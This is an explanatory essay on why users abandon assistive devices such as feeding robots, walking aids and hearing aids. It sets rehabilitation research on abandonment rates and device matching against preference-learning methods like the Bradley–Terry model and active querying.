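# Why personalised assistive systems fail their users and what preference learning misses

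## Assistive systems and how they learn what a user wants

An assistive system is any device, robot or software agent that helps a disabled or older person do something that would otherwise be difficult or impossible for them. Examples include walking frames, hearing aids and robot arms that feed people. Engineers increasingly build these systems to learn from the user's feedback so that they suit that person better. Yet people stop using many assistive devices. Rehabilitation professionals, preference-learning engineers, disability scholars and researchers who prioritise user control give different reasons why a system fitted to its user may still fail that user.

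A robotic feeding arm illustrates what an assistive system has to adapt to its user. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, by Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, describes an arm that mounts on a power wheelchair or a hospital table. The user taps a piece of food on a phone or tablet, and the arm skewers it with a fork and moves it to a point near the user's mouth. The right speed near the face and the right stopping distance from the lips differ from one eater to the next. According to the University of Washington's *assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025), Jonathan Ko used the arm at home for five days and ten meals. Ko, who has quadriplegia, was a community researcher on the project, a disabled person who works on a research team as a partner. An earlier community researcher on the same team had for a long time let only his mother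 feed him, explaining that "eating is so individualized, with so many intricacies".

Help with meals affects more than a person's comfort. For *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service*, Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira (2026) worked with six disabled people who need this help. One participant often goes to restaurants with friends but orders only a drink and takes food home.

### What counts as an assistive system

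The World Health Organization's *Assistive technology* (2024) defines an assistive product as an external product whose primary purpose is to maintain or improve a person's functioning and independence. It names six domains (mobility, vision, hearing, communication, cognition and self-care) and includes software and apps as well as wheelchairs and spectacles. It estimates that more than 2.5 billion people need at least one such product.

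WHO classes a product as assistive by its purpose, which leaves out general-purpose software that a disabled person may rely on all day, so it makes more sense to go by use. A recent example is the computer-use agent, a program that takes an instruction in ordinary language and then clicks and types its way through other programs. Developers did not build these agents specifically for blind people, but blind people have more to gain from them than most. A blind person usually works a computer through a screen reader, which speaks the contents of the screen one item at a time, while the programs themselves are designed for people who can see the layout and point at it. In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave eight blind people such an agent, with an added accessible interface, for three weeks of everyday work. The participants issued 1,258 commands in 12 applications,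 and GPT-5, by then an older model, fully completed 52.5% of them.

Software agents also have to get their users' preferences right. Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Morae* that one participant in a field study with blind and low-vision people asked an agent to buy the cheapest sparkling water. Several products tied for the lowest price, and the agent picked one without mentioning that the others came in different flavours or had better ratings. For 13% of the requests that the agent could in principle carry out, several options similarly fit the request and the agent chose one arbitrarily.

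Abandonment means stopping the use of an assistive device one has obtained, for whatever reason. Petrie, Carmien and Lewis (2018), in *Assistive Technology Abandonment*, point out that some abandonment is positive. For example, smartphone apps have replaced the dedicated gadgets that blind people used to carry to hear the colour of a garment. Some of the autistic adults in *Employment-Related Assistive Technology Needs in Autistic Adults* gave up a tool because they had learned what it taught. Barak Ventura, Hamilton-Fletcher and Rizzo (2026), in *From abandonment to adoption*, also count replacement by a different type of device as abandonment.

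Even in a single small study, the reasons people stop using a device can be hard to separate. In *Nonuse and Nonpurchase of Assistive Devices After Stroke*, nine of ten participants had used a standing frame during inpatient rehabilitation, but none kept using one after discharge. Some had recovered enough to do without it. Others found the frame too expensive or too bulky for the home, and one person still needed a frame but could not get one. The frames belonged to the hospital, so these people had no device of their own to abandon. An abandonment rate, such as the 78% that some studies report for hearing aids, therefore counts people who stopped using a device, whether or not the device failed.

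### Three ways to fit a system to a person

Personalisation means changing how a system behaves to suit one person. A professional, the user or a learning algorithm can make the change.

Historically, professionals have done most of the personalisation. An occupational therapist (a clinician who helps people manage everyday activities) or an equipment specialist assesses the person, picks a device and adjusts it. Petrie and colleagues describe the job as requiring knowledge of both the available systems and the user's wishes, needs and abilities. Robotics laboratories have often worked in a similar way, with a researcher adjusting the robot's behaviour based on what they know about a participant.

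When the user sets the behaviour directly, this is usually called customisation. The feeding arm that Ko used, for example, has a settings menu where the user can choose how far from the mouth the fork stops and how fast it moves near the face. The user can also change the positions the arm passes through on its way, and whether it waits for a command between steps or carries on by itself. After changing a setting, the user can try out the resulting motion at once.

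The third way is preference learning, which estimates what a person wants from their ratings, comparisons, corrections or comments and acts on the estimate. It is attractive because most people can recognise a motion they like when they see one, whereas customising a robot requires knowing that a setting exists and which value to give it. But users give up direct control of the setting, because the algorithm chooses its value based on their feedback.

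Real systems mix the three ways of fitting. *WAFFLE* (Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on data from 14 people without impairments to predict when a person will want the next bite. Each user then picks a threshold for how assertively the robot acts on those predictions, so the timing is learned and the assertiveness is customised. In *FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025), users of a mealtime robot say or type what they would like changed, and a large language model edits the robot's program within safe limits. Two community researchers personalised the robot in their own homes. An occupational therapist who had never seen it before also personalised it, so the same tool can serve the first or second way of fitting, depending on who uses it.

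### Preference learning step by step

*Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure for a robot arm that hands objects to people, and the same procedure applies to feeding with little change.

Learning starts with the options, which are the motions the arm could make. A motion is a long sequence of positions and commands, too detailed to learn from directly, so engineers reduce each one to a short list of numbers called features. For a feeding arm, two natural features are the fork's speed over the last stretch of the motion and its closest distance to the user's face. Engineers can write the features by hand or have another algorithm extract them from recorded motions.

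The user then compares two or more motions that the robot performs live or on video. This is a pairwise comparison if there are two motions and a ranking if there are more. In the user study for *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (2024), participants dragged boxes into order from worst to best. They could set a favourite aside, and at any time they could press a button to see the motion that currently had the highest estimated score. The algorithm may also choose which motions to show, selecting those for which the user's answer should be most informative. Engineers call this active querying.

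The system then uses the user's answer to estimate the reward function, which gives each possible behaviour a numerical score. The system ranks behaviours by this score, which is meant to represent what the user wants. In the most common form, the reward is a weighted sum of the features. The more someone dislikes speed, the more negative their weight on speed. Engineers can also write such a function without consulting anyone. *PrefCLM* (2024) describes a simulated feeding task whose built-in reward function gives credit for food that reaches the mouth and subtracts for distance from the mouth, high speed and misplaced force, all with default weights. Those defaults are enough to train a robot to bring a spoon near a mouth, but preference learning is meant to find the weights that reflect a particular person's preferences.

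Last, the robot chooses the behaviour with the highest estimated reward.

The mathematics sits between the answer and the reward function. The user does not report a reward. They only pick A or B, so the algorithm needs a rule that connects picks with rewards, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry rule, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards that the user attaches to two motions. Then

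P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the reward for motion A is 1 point higher than the reward for motion B, the user picks A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73% of the time. If the rewards are equal, the user picks each motion 50% of the time. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. The rule describes a "noisily rational" user, who tends to pick the motion they prefer but makes mistakes, more often when the two motions are nearly equally good.

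The algorithm uses the rule in reverse to infer a user's preferences from their answers. Suppose it starts with two equally likely hypotheses: that a slow approach is worth 1 point more to the user than a fast one, or that it is worth 1 point less. The user then picks the slow approach, which was 73% likely under the first hypothesis and 27% likely under the second. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the first hypothesis rises from 50% to 73%. A second slow pick raises it to 88% and a third to 95%, while each fast pick cancels one slow pick. Practical versions apply the same method to many features at once, with a continuous range of possible weights.

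An alternative is to collect all the answers first and then find the reward function that makes them most probable as a set. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, presents this as the standard way to build a chatbot's reward model. Assistive robotics and chatbot training thus share a formula and its mathematical limits. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several of these limits. The formula requires preferences to be transitive (someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C), and it reduces everything a person cares about to a single number.

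Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, give the example of a user who prefers a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, but strongly dislikes a robot that is both fast and silent because it startles them. Shankar and colleagues present this as intransitivity. It looks more like a problem for the weighted sum, since adding a feature for "fast and silent" would fix it, if an engineer thought to include one.

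### Ratings, comparisons, corrections and comments

Comparisons are one of several kinds of feedback. With a rating, the user judges one behaviour by itself, for instance by choosing slow, medium or fast on a questionnaire. Ratings are quick to give, but one person's "slow" is another's "medium". Shankar and colleagues cite this as the reason researchers moved towards comparisons, in which the user only chooses the better of two behaviours.

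In a physical correction, the user pushes the arm off its path while it moves, and the algorithm treats the new path as better than the old one. Users can also demonstrate a whole motion. Some feedback requires no deliberate effort from the user. *PARAssist* (2026) describes a robot that watched people do their share of a joint task, such as making pizza, and used what it saw to estimate their preferences. The robot also used either-or answers that people gave by pressing buttons on a table.

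Large language models have made it practical to learn preferences from spoken or typed comments. Shankar and colleagues ask the user to watch a robot work in a kitchen and then comment freely. A language model turns the comments into rules with a default and exceptions, such as keeping a medium distance in general but a large one when approaching from the user's side. The result is a set of decision trees, built without a reward function or the Bradley–Terry rule.

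### Five assumptions about the user

Transitivity and the single score are assumptions about how a person's preferences are structured. The standard method, which learns a reward function from comparisons, also makes five assumptions about the person's situation, and these matter more for assistive systems.

1. Answers are cheap. A single answer shifts the estimate only a little, so the method needs many of them, and the Bradley–Terry rule has no term for the effort of giving one. When Dennler and colleagues tested their algorithms in simulation, each simulated user ranked four options thirty times over. Shankar and colleagues state the assumption outright: traditional preference learning supposes that users can provide extensive, repeated feedback.

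2. The reward function is fixed. The algorithm treats all of a user's answers as evidence about one set of weights. An answer from a good morning in March and one from a tired evening in June count equally, and if they conflict, the algorithm puts the conflict down to noise.

3. The person answering is the person served. In the formula, r belongs to whoever does the picking. If a carer answers as a proxy, the calculation runs exactly as before and produces the carer's reward function, which the robot then applies to somebody else. Pooling answers does not get round this. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that comparisons from many evaluators yield one score that depends on who was sampled and how, and not a neutral human preference. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) adds a formal result: when evaluators differ, pairwise comparisons alone cannot recover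 the mix of preferences among them.

4. The options shown include what the person wants. The chances of picking A and of picking B add up to 100%, which leaves no room for "neither". The robot can only ever choose the best of the motions that its engineers made available, described by the features they thought of. Even free comments run up against this limit. The users in the kitchen study could say anything, but the robot's speed had to come out as low, medium or high.

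5. Choices reveal what benefits the person. The reward function is an estimate of what the user will pick, and the robot maximises it as if it measured how well the user fares. Someone who keeps picking the fastest approach will get the fastest approach, whether or not they eat more comfortably that way.

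## What rehabilitation research found about abandoned devices

Rehabilitation researchers were counting abandoned devices and asking people why they had given them up long before robots learned preferences from comparisons. Much of the later work builds on *Predictors of Assistive Technology Abandonment*, for which Phillips and Zhao (1993) surveyed 227 adults with various disabilities about how they had chosen and obtained their devices, how well the devices performed and whether they still used them. The respondents had completely abandoned 29.3% of the devices. They gave up mobility aids more often than other kinds, and abandonment was most common during the first year and after five years of use.

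Four factors went with abandonment:

- Whoever selected the device had not taken the user's opinion into account.
- The user had obtained the device easily.
- The device performed poorly.
- The user's needs or priorities had changed.

Petrie and colleagues report that changed needs had the strongest association with abandonment, and infer that people tend to give up devices that are hard to reconfigure. That is encouraging for engineers who want systems to adjust themselves. But ignoring users' opinions and easy procurement both concern how a person came to have the device, before it could adjust to them. For example, a feeding arm can learn the right speed to move near someone's face even if that person never asked for the arm.

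The association between easy procurement and abandonment is surprising, since one would expect people to benefit from getting a device without a struggle. Perhaps the service fails to assess people properly, as when a hospital store hands over a walking stick and nobody checks whether it suits the person. Or the stick may have been so cheap and easy to get that its owner lost nothing by leaving it in a cupboard, which is hardly a failure. The association fits both explanations. Phillips and Zhao concluded that services should involve users more and plan for their long-term needs.

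### Why the rates differ

A figure close to 29.3% has since become a rule of thumb. Atlas of Science's *How much does abandonment of assistive technology cost Italy's national health service?* describes general agreement that about 30% of users have abandoned a device one year after receiving it, and says 30% is the line between low and high abandonment. But Phillips and Zhao counted devices rather than users, and their total includes devices that people had kept for more than five years before giving them up, so it is not a one-year rate.

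*Assistive Technology Use and Abandonment among College Students with Disabilities* (Riemer-Reiss and Wacker, 1999) reports on telephone interviews with 53 students who used a campus disability centre. The students had experience with 134 devices and had abandoned 51, but the abandonment rate is uncertain. It is 38% if the 134 include the abandoned devices, and 28% (51 out of 185) if they do not. The wheelchair counts support the lower rate. Four students used a wheelchair and six had given one up, so the devices in use cannot include the abandoned ones. Only 20% of the students the researchers tried to recruit took part.

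In *Dissatisfaction and Nonuse of Assistive Devices Among Frail Elders* (2002), Mann and colleagues report a much lower figure. Their 1,056 participants owned an average of 14.2 devices each and used 84.8% of them, leaving 15.2% unused. But this counts only devices people still owned, so it misses any they had thrown away.

Researchers can avoid that problem by starting from the day someone receives a device, although they often stop following up after a few months. Barak Ventura and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which patients of a low-vision clinic had abandoned 17% of their magnifiers, filters and similar aids at three months. Older studies of optical aids had found rates between 17% and 50%. *Nonuse and Nonpurchase of Assistive Devices After Stroke* summarises an Italian survey of 749 people who had received a device from the national health service. Within seven months, 17.9% of them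 had abandoned it, and two in five of those had never used it. The same article describes 47 adults who went home from an inpatient rehabilitation unit with 128 prescribed devices. Three months later they were using 86 of them, so a third were out of use.

Some devices have a reputation for being abandoned, but there is no good figure for how often it happens. Communication aids, which produce speech for people who have little or none of their own, are an example. *Telling tales* (Waller, 2018), written by a rehabilitation engineer who has cerebral palsy, describes their abandonment as high and gives reasons for it, but doesn't give an overall rate.

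The highest abandonment rate still cited is 78%, for hearing aids. Barak Ventura and colleagues repeated it in January 2026 and called it contemporary, but their source is the 2005 edition of *Living in the State of Stuck*, a book by the American psychologist Marcia Scherer. Petrie and colleagues had credited the figure to the 1996 edition and a 1999 conference paper. So it was in print by the end of the 1990s, before digital hearing aids became standard.

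Both groups write "up to 78%", so the figure is the highest rate reported, not a typical one. Neither gives a sample size, a follow-up period or a definition of abandonment. The figure is also easy to confuse with low uptake. Only about 20–30% of the people who could benefit from a hearing aid get one, but those who never had one don't count as having abandoned it.

The 78% figure does not hold for hearing aids today. Hearing aids may still do worse than most devices, since the frail older people in *Dissatisfaction and Nonuse of Assistive Devices Among Frail Elders* were less satisfied with their hearing devices than with any other category. None of the students Riemer-Reiss and Wacker interviewed had abandoned a hearing device, but only four used one. The interviews were also conducted by telephone, which gave people who could not hear well on the phone a good reason not to volunteer.

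### What an abandonment rate leaves out

These rates are much higher when they include people who no longer need a device. Among the 47 adults who went home from inpatient rehabilitation, improved functioning accounted for about half of the nonuse. Without those cases, the rate at three months falls from 33% to roughly 16%. Similarly, almost half of the reasons that frail older people gave for not using a device were that they didn't need it. That is a judgement a professional might disagree with, but it is a different reason from "it doesn't work" or "it hurts".

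Researchers also define abandonment differently. Some count disuse for any reason, but the Korean study *Nonuse and Nonpurchase of Assistive Devices After Stroke* uses "abandonment" only for a mismatch between the device and the person or their surroundings, and "discontinuation" when the person no longer needs the device. The researchers often could not tell which had happened. All five people who had used a walker stopped because their walking had improved, which was clearly discontinuation. Ankle-foot orthoses, which brace a weak ankle, were harder to classify. Four of the six people who had worn one had stopped, and their reasons included a foot that kept changing shape, the trouble of putting the brace on, better walking and a switch to a cane.

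Abandoning a device can leave a user better off. Walsh and Petrie, in *Understanding the Lived Experience of Five Individuals with Mobility Aids* (2016), describe a woman with multiple sclerosis who received two walking aids from Britain's National Health Service (NHS). She could not work the brake on the wheeled walker because her left hand was weak, and the other frame was heavy, ugly and would not fold to fit in a car. She gave up both, which a survey would record as two abandoned devices, but she then found a light walker online and liked it so much that she bought another when it wore out.

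A second woman in the same study kept her NHS walker, although its seat was unsafe for her to sit on and its brakes did not hold. She found it frightening but still took it out now and then, when she dared. Because she had not abandoned it, she would be counted as a user in a survey, and a service could take this as proof that it had chosen the right device. Petrie and colleagues complain that services often rely on no other proof.

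Most of the evidence also depends on memory. The participants in *Nonuse and Nonpurchase of Assistive Devices After Stroke* had lived with the effects of their strokes for 13.9 years on average, and they were recalling equipment from their first weeks in hospital. Carers joined some of the interviews, and if a carer and a participant disagreed, the interviewers settled the difference during the interview and recorded one joint answer. Memory may distort the predictors of abandonment as well as the rates. Someone who hates a device may remember having had no say in choosing it, while someone who is happy with theirs may forget that the therapist brought it without consulting them.

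To record people's experiences with mobility aids close to when they happen, Petrie and colleagues built two phone apps. One sends a short questionnaire seven times a day, at unpredictable times. It asks what the person was just doing, whether they were using the aid, whether it gave them trouble, and how tired they feel. With the other app, people report problems as they occur. The researchers had only piloted the apps, and phones in power-saving mode delayed or lost some of the prompts. Seven questionnaires a day is also a lot to ask of someone who is tired.

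Even with better data, the four factors that Phillips and Zhao identified would still be associations, not proven causes. A service that ignores its users' opinions may also be short of money, stock poor equipment and never follow up, and it is hard to tell from a survey of users which of these led people to abandon their devices. A health service that mistook easy procurement for a cause could make devices harder to get. Its abandonment rate might well fall, but fewer people would have a device they need. The ten people in the Korean interviews already said they needed an average of 1.3 devices each that they had not bought, most often because they could not find a suitable product.

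Researchers have rarely studied long-term use, even of fashionable technology. In *Factors Influencing Adoption and Sustained Use of Rehabilitation Technologies*, Olsen, Lim and colleagues reviewed 42 articles from the neighbouring field of equipment for regaining function, such as therapy robots and virtual reality. Of these, 25 dealt only with adoption and two only with sustained use.

Researchers have almost no data on people abandoning AI-based aids. Barak Ventura and colleagues, who write about blindness and low vision, suspect that people drop apps at least as often as hearing aids, but they call the evidence anecdotal and say that claims about the abandonment of AI aids are still hypotheses. They want researchers to follow users over time, analyse usage logs and report how many people still use a product after 30, 90 and 365 days. Logs would make researchers rely much less on users'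 memories, but they wouldn't show why someone stopped. The person may have recovered, found a better app, given up in frustration or lost the product because its maker withdrew it.

### Matching the person, the device and the setting

Rehabilitation professionals hold that a device fails when it does not match the person and the place where they use it. The case for this view does not depend on any particular rate of abandonment. Since people and places change, these professionals see fitting as a continuing service. Someone assesses the person, lets them try devices, trains them and then keeps checking how they get on. Petrie and colleagues quote Scherer and her co-author Jan Galvin, who call it a myth that a user's requirements "need to be assessed just once" and say this belief is one of the major causes of mismatch.

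A 2020 Korean national survey gives this view some support. Among people with disabilities from brain injury or disease who owned a device but did not use it, 39.9% said the device did not suit them, 23.1% said their environment made it hard to use, and 22.5% said their body had changed since they got it. These answers correspond fairly well to the device, the setting and the person, although "did not suit me" could cover many different problems.

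In the stroke interviews reported in *Nonuse and Nonpurchase of Assistive Devices After Stroke*, both people who had owned a powered scooter gave it up because frequent kerbs made it more of a hindrance than a help. Three of five people stopped using a bath chair, which took up too much space in a narrow bathroom. All three who had worn a brace to stop the shoulder from dislocating abandoned it because the weight of the arm hurt their neck and shoulder.

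Scherer's Matching Person and Technology model is the best-known attempt to turn this idea into a procedure. It sorts the influences on use into three groups. The first is the person's abilities, expectations, moods and habits. The second is the technology's function, comfort, appearance and cost. The third is the setting, which Scherer calls the milieu and which includes the home, the workplace and the people who might help or stare. Nonuse results from a mismatch among these groups. *Predisposition to the Use/Non-Use of Mobility Aids in People with Neurological Impairment* (Jiménez Arberas, Pousada García and Ordoñez Fernández, 2026) lists three ways the mismatch can arise: too little training, the wrong choice of device, or a failure to customise it.

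The model comes with questionnaires. The main one for assistive devices, the Assistive Technology Device Predisposition Assessment, has four parts:

- Nine items on how the person functions, in areas such as sight and hearing.
- Twelve items on areas of life such as self-care, comfort and the freedom to go where one wants, with a request to mark where improvement matters most.
- Thirty-three items on psychosocial matters, such as whether the person often feels frustrated, has goals or gets on with their therapist.
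- Twelve items on one particular device, including whether it feels safe, whether it fits the person's habits, whether they have the stamina to use it, and whether they feel self-conscious using it with family, with friends, at work or in public.

In the Spanish study by Jiménez Arberas and colleagues, working through these items with a researcher took between 25 and 60 minutes.

The woman who gave up both of her NHS walking aids shows what the model is for. The walker's brake had to be worked with her left hand, which was weak. The frame did not fold, although she travelled by car, and she cared how an aid looked and called it "big, hefty and ugly". An hour of questions about her hands, her car and her feelings would have ruled out both aids before anyone delivered them, but it would not have got her a better walker, because the NHS had nothing else to offer.

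The questionnaire covers far more of a person's life than preference learning does, but goes into far less detail about the machine. A reward function built from the fork's speed and its distance from the face has no term for whether the eater minds using a robot in front of friends. The questionnaire has an item for that, but nobody could work out from the answers how fast the fork should move. The questionnaire helps a professional and a user decide whether to get a feeding arm, and what else would have to change if they did.

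It is less clear how well the questionnaire predicts abandonment. Jiménez Arberas and colleagues gave it to 80 people with neurological conditions, 14 of whom had stopped or interrupted their use of a mobility device. No item's scores differed significantly between those 14 and the rest. In a separate analysis, three items correlated with stopping: aspiring to go to school or work, often feeling frustrated or overwhelmed, and often feeling angry. But the questionnaire has 66 items, so at the usual 5% threshold about three should correlate with stopping by chance alone.

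The researchers still see potential in the questionnaire, and a group of 14 is too small to rule out real differences. The 14 had also already stopped using their devices when they answered, so the study could not test whether the questionnaire could predict who would stop. For now, there is better reason to use it as a checklist for a conversation than to predict abandonment.

Devices made specially for their users still need follow-up. Over six years, engineering students at Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts built 15 assistive devices for children and young adults. Hoffman and Ault traced what happened to them in *A Retrospective Study of the Use and Abandonment of Assistive Devices* and found that the reasons for abandonment were much the same as for devices obtained in other ways.

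### Does a better service reduce abandonment?

Verza, Carvalho and colleagues (2006), in *An interdisciplinary approach to evaluating the need for assistive technology*, report the most striking figures in favour of interdisciplinary assessment. They studied 54 people with multiple sclerosis who obtained 151 devices through a rehabilitation centre in northern Italy between 1997 and 2002. Until the end of 1999, a physician prescribed each device on a physical therapist's recommendation. From 2000, an occupational therapist and a psychologist joined them, and all four assessed each patient using a standard protocol. Patients abandoned 37.3% of the 67 devices from the earlier period and 9.5% of the 84 from the later one.

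This is a before-and-after comparison with no control group, so other changes around 2000, such as in the models on sale or the mix of patients, could have contributed. The patients obtained nearly three devices each on average, so a few dissatisfied people could account for a large share of the 25.

Patients may also have had less time to abandon devices from the later period. That cannot explain most of the drop, because in both periods most abandoned devices went out of use immediately or within a year. If 28 of the 84 later devices arrived in the final year, none of the eight known abandonments was among them, and patients later abandoned those 28 at the old rate of 37.3%, there would be about ten more abandoned devices. The later rate would then be 21%, still far below the earlier rate.

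So the improvement is probably real, though perhaps smaller than it looks. Its cause is less clear. Verza and colleagues compared two ways of working that differed both in the professions involved and in the use of a protocol, so a manager who can afford one more member of staff cannot tell from the result whether to hire an occupational therapist or a psychologist.

*Nonuse and Nonpurchase of Assistive Devices After Stroke* cites a trial in which older adults who received extra training at home after a stroke used their devices more and were more satisfied with them. It also cites a study that followed hospital patients after occupational therapists had recommended grab rails and aids for bathing, toileting and dressing. Three things predicted whether people used the equipment at home: how they perceived it, whether they were anxious, and whether they could recall their training. Having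 a choice of device was also strongly related to use, but it was not included in the final statistical model. This slightly weakens the usual reading of Phillips and Zhao, since being consulted may matter partly because people who choose a device think better of it.

People interviewed about assistive technology mostly agree that training helps. Malden, McGill and colleagues, in *Patient and Carer-Related Facilitators and Barriers to the Adoption of Assistive Technologies* (2025), reviewed 95 qualitative studies of technology in the care of older adults, including sensors, alarms, telehealth and robots. Tailored training helped people use the technology, as did informal support and encouragement from people they trusted. The most common barrier was poor usability, such as small text, fiddly controls and complicated screens. Most of the studies were small, with a moderate or high risk of bias,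 and only five adequately considered how the researchers might have influenced the participants. In some cases, training may also be making up for bad design, since people would need less of it to use a simpler screen.

People can receive very little training or follow-up with their devices. One of the women whom Walsh and Petrie interviewed got a couple of walks up and down her street with a physiotherapist, who told her to stop holding the brakes on her walker, though she could not use it without holding them. Neither she nor the other walker user heard from the physiotherapist again about how the device was working. Both wheelchair users had taught themselves, one largely by falling out. Only the man with two prosthetic legs had thorough training and regular follow-up. Even he said that seeing what other amputees could do had meant more to him than any professional's advice, and a service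 run entirely by clinicians would miss that kind of help.

More contact with professionals can be unwelcome. *Acceptability and usability of assistive equipment and technology* (2024), a study with occupational therapists who work with people with multiple sclerosis, points to a lack of training and follow-up as reasons for abandonment. It also cites evidence that some people with the condition felt "forced to try new devices". A follow-up visit can give a person the chance to say that the device was a mistake, but it can also become an inspection if the visitor has already decided that the person ought to be using it.

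For communication aids, everyone around the user needs training too. Waller explains that a specialist service may assess someone and prescribe the equipment, but daily use then depends on relatives, teachers and care staff who have had little or no training. Many users fall back on a paper board or signals for yes and no.

People speak at 125 to 185 words per minute. Someone who selects words by pressing a single switch as the device highlights one row of symbols after another may manage about two words per minute, and direct selection gives eight to ten. Even if a therapist fits the switch perfectly and trains the whole family, the user will still be too slow to join in an ordinary conversation. Waller therefore wants both better training and better devices, designed with the people who will use them.

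### Scarce and expensive services

One objection is that few people get this kind of service, and giving it to everyone would cost too much. Four professionals assessed each patient at the Italian centre. *Perspectives of Multidisciplinary Professional Teams during Assessment Processes for ATD Selection*, a study of Japan's public provision system, stresses that assessment and adjustment are highly specialised work. Billions of people need assistive products, so providing a team of four for each of them is not feasible.

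Abandoned devices also cost money. If the Italian results hold, team assessment prevents about 28 abandonments for every 100 devices. Counting only the price of the equipment, assessment pays for itself if it costs less than 28% of the device's price. On this basis, an hour or two of a team's time would easily be justified for a powered wheelchair but not for a bath mat.

The calculation leaves out the main benefit, that the person ends up with something they can use. It also leaves out a later loss to users. According to Barak Ventura and colleagues, insurers often regard abandoned devices as wasted money and may refuse to pay for such devices in future, so one bad match can make the next device harder to get.

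It therefore makes sense to allocate specialist time according to the complexity of the device. According to the Japanese study, some universal design products need no careful selection, while other devices require an assessment of the user's body, activities, surroundings and preferences. Specialists can also share their knowledge more widely by advising ordinary rehabilitation teams, as in the service at the G.F. Strong Rehab Centre in Canada described in *Assistive technology assessments in a tertiary-care rehabilitation facility*.

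Users can do part of the assessment themselves. Therapists sometimes ask people to measure themselves and their furniture at home to determine whether a raised toilet seat or a bath board will fit. Spiliotopoulou, Atwal and McIntyre (2017), in *The use of evidence-based guidance to enable reliable and accurate measurements*, asked 26 older people and 25 health professionals to measure a bath, a toilet, a bed, stairs and chairs, first with only a tape measure and then with an illustrated booklet.

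Without the booklet, participants left 40 measurements blank, and older people accounted for 34 of them. With it, they completed 36 of the 40, and 29 of those were within 50 millimetres of an expert's figure, the largest error that participants had considered acceptable. However, Spiliotopoulou and colleagues tested only measuring, at a mobility centre, and did not follow participants up to see whether better measurements led to equipment that people kept. An earlier survey found that only 16% of responding NHS trusts and social care services used any such guidance.

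Follow-up is the hardest part to provide cheaply, and it achieves little if nobody will pay for the changes it shows are needed. South Korea's public schemes reimburse each type of device once in a fixed period, such as five years for a manual wheelchair and six for a powered one. Some people in the stroke interviews had feet that changed shape before they were eligible for a new brace, and they thought it unfair that the same period applied to everybody. Even if a therapist had visited them every month and confirmed that the brace no longer fitted, they would still have had to wait or pay for a new one themselves.

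Software, by contrast, takes almost no effort to adjust once someone knows what to change. Even a generous service might send a therapist only a few times a year, but a feeding arm could need a small adjustment at any meal. A learning system is present at every meal, so it would have an advantage over the therapist if it could find out what to change without tiring the user.

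## The case for better preference learning

Engineers who work on preference learning believe that a system can fit its user better by asking well-chosen questions. They point first to how much people differ. In *Effects of personalizing hearing-aid parameter settings using a real-time machine-learning approach* (Jensen, Balling and Nielsen, 2019), 20 people with hearing loss adjusted the same model of hearing aid while listening to the same sounds. Their adjustments covered the whole range the software allowed, and no single change to the standard settings would have suited everyone.

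One person can also need different settings within a few minutes. In *Patient-Preferred Prosthetic Ankle-Foot Alignment for Ramps and Level-Ground Walking*, seven people with below-knee amputations tried a prosthetic ankle at different angles. Compared with level ground, they wanted the toes an average of 7.8° higher for walking up a ramp and 5.3° lower for walking down.

Professionals have too little time to deal with this much variation. A powered knee and ankle prosthesis can have 140 adjustable parameters, and tuning the device took about five hours even after researchers had worked out which parameters could change together.

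Professionals may also be poor judges of what a user would choose. In *Comparing preference of ankle–foot stiffness in below-knee amputees and prosthetists*, Shepherd and Rouse (2020) had seven people walk on a prosthetic foot of adjustable stiffness while prosthetists, the specialists who fit artificial limbs, watched from the side. After each short walk, everyone privately indicated whether they would make the foot stiffer or softer. The prosthetists preferred a foot 26% stiffer than the users did and were much less consistent. When the foot was about 6% stiffer than a user's ideal, the user asked for a softer one 84% of the time. The prosthetists were that consistent only when the foot was about 23% stiffer than their ideal. The experiment shows that prosthetists can tell little about a user's preference by watching, but in a clinic they would also have talked to the user.

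Users know when something feels wrong but often can't name the parameter to change. Shepherd and Rouse point out that someone with a prosthetic foot is unlikely to ask for a less stiff ankle but may complain of "walking uphill". *Perceptual Effects of Adjusting Hearing-Aid Gain by Means of a Machine-Learning Approach* (Jensen, Hau and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about hearing aids, whose users may want a different sound without being able to describe it. Comparing settings lets users express a preference without having to describe it, and a learning system can keep offering comparisons long after the professional's last visit.

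### Choosing the next question

Every comparison takes some effort, so engineers want to learn as much as possible from each one. Active querying does this by repeating four steps:

1. Keep a probability for each reward function that the user might have.
2. For each question the system could ask, calculate how much the answer is expected to reduce the uncertainty.
3. Ask the question with the largest expected reduction.
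4. Update the probabilities with Bayes' rule.

Suppose a feeding arm has three parameters: speed near the face, stopping distance and the pause between bites. Each has three levels, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible settings. Suppose also that exactly one setting is right for the user, and that at the start each of the 27 is equally likely to be the right one.

Engineers measure uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities, so 27 equally likely settings amount to log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits. A yes-or-no question yields at most one bit on average, and only if yes and no are equally likely. "Is this exact setting right?" yields only about 0.23 bits, because the answer is almost certainly no. "Do you want the slow speed?" has a one-in-three chance of a yes and yields 0.92 bits. A question that divides the settings into groups of 13 and 14 yields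 almost exactly one bit.

If each question divides the remaining settings as evenly as possible, the number left falls from 27 to at most 14, then 7, 4, 2 and 1, so five error-free answers are enough. Four would be too few because four yes-or-no answers have only 16 possible combinations. Asking about one parameter at a time could take six questions, two for each of the three parameters.

Real users make mistakes and change their minds. If answers are right 90% of the time, each provides at most 0.53 bits, and the system needs at least nine answers on average to become nearly certain. If answers are right 73% of the time, as the Bradley–Terry rule predicts when two motions differ by one point of reward, each provides at most 0.16 bits and the minimum rises to about 30.

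These are lower limits, because an arm that can only show two motions and ask which is better will rarely find a comparison that splits the possibilities evenly.

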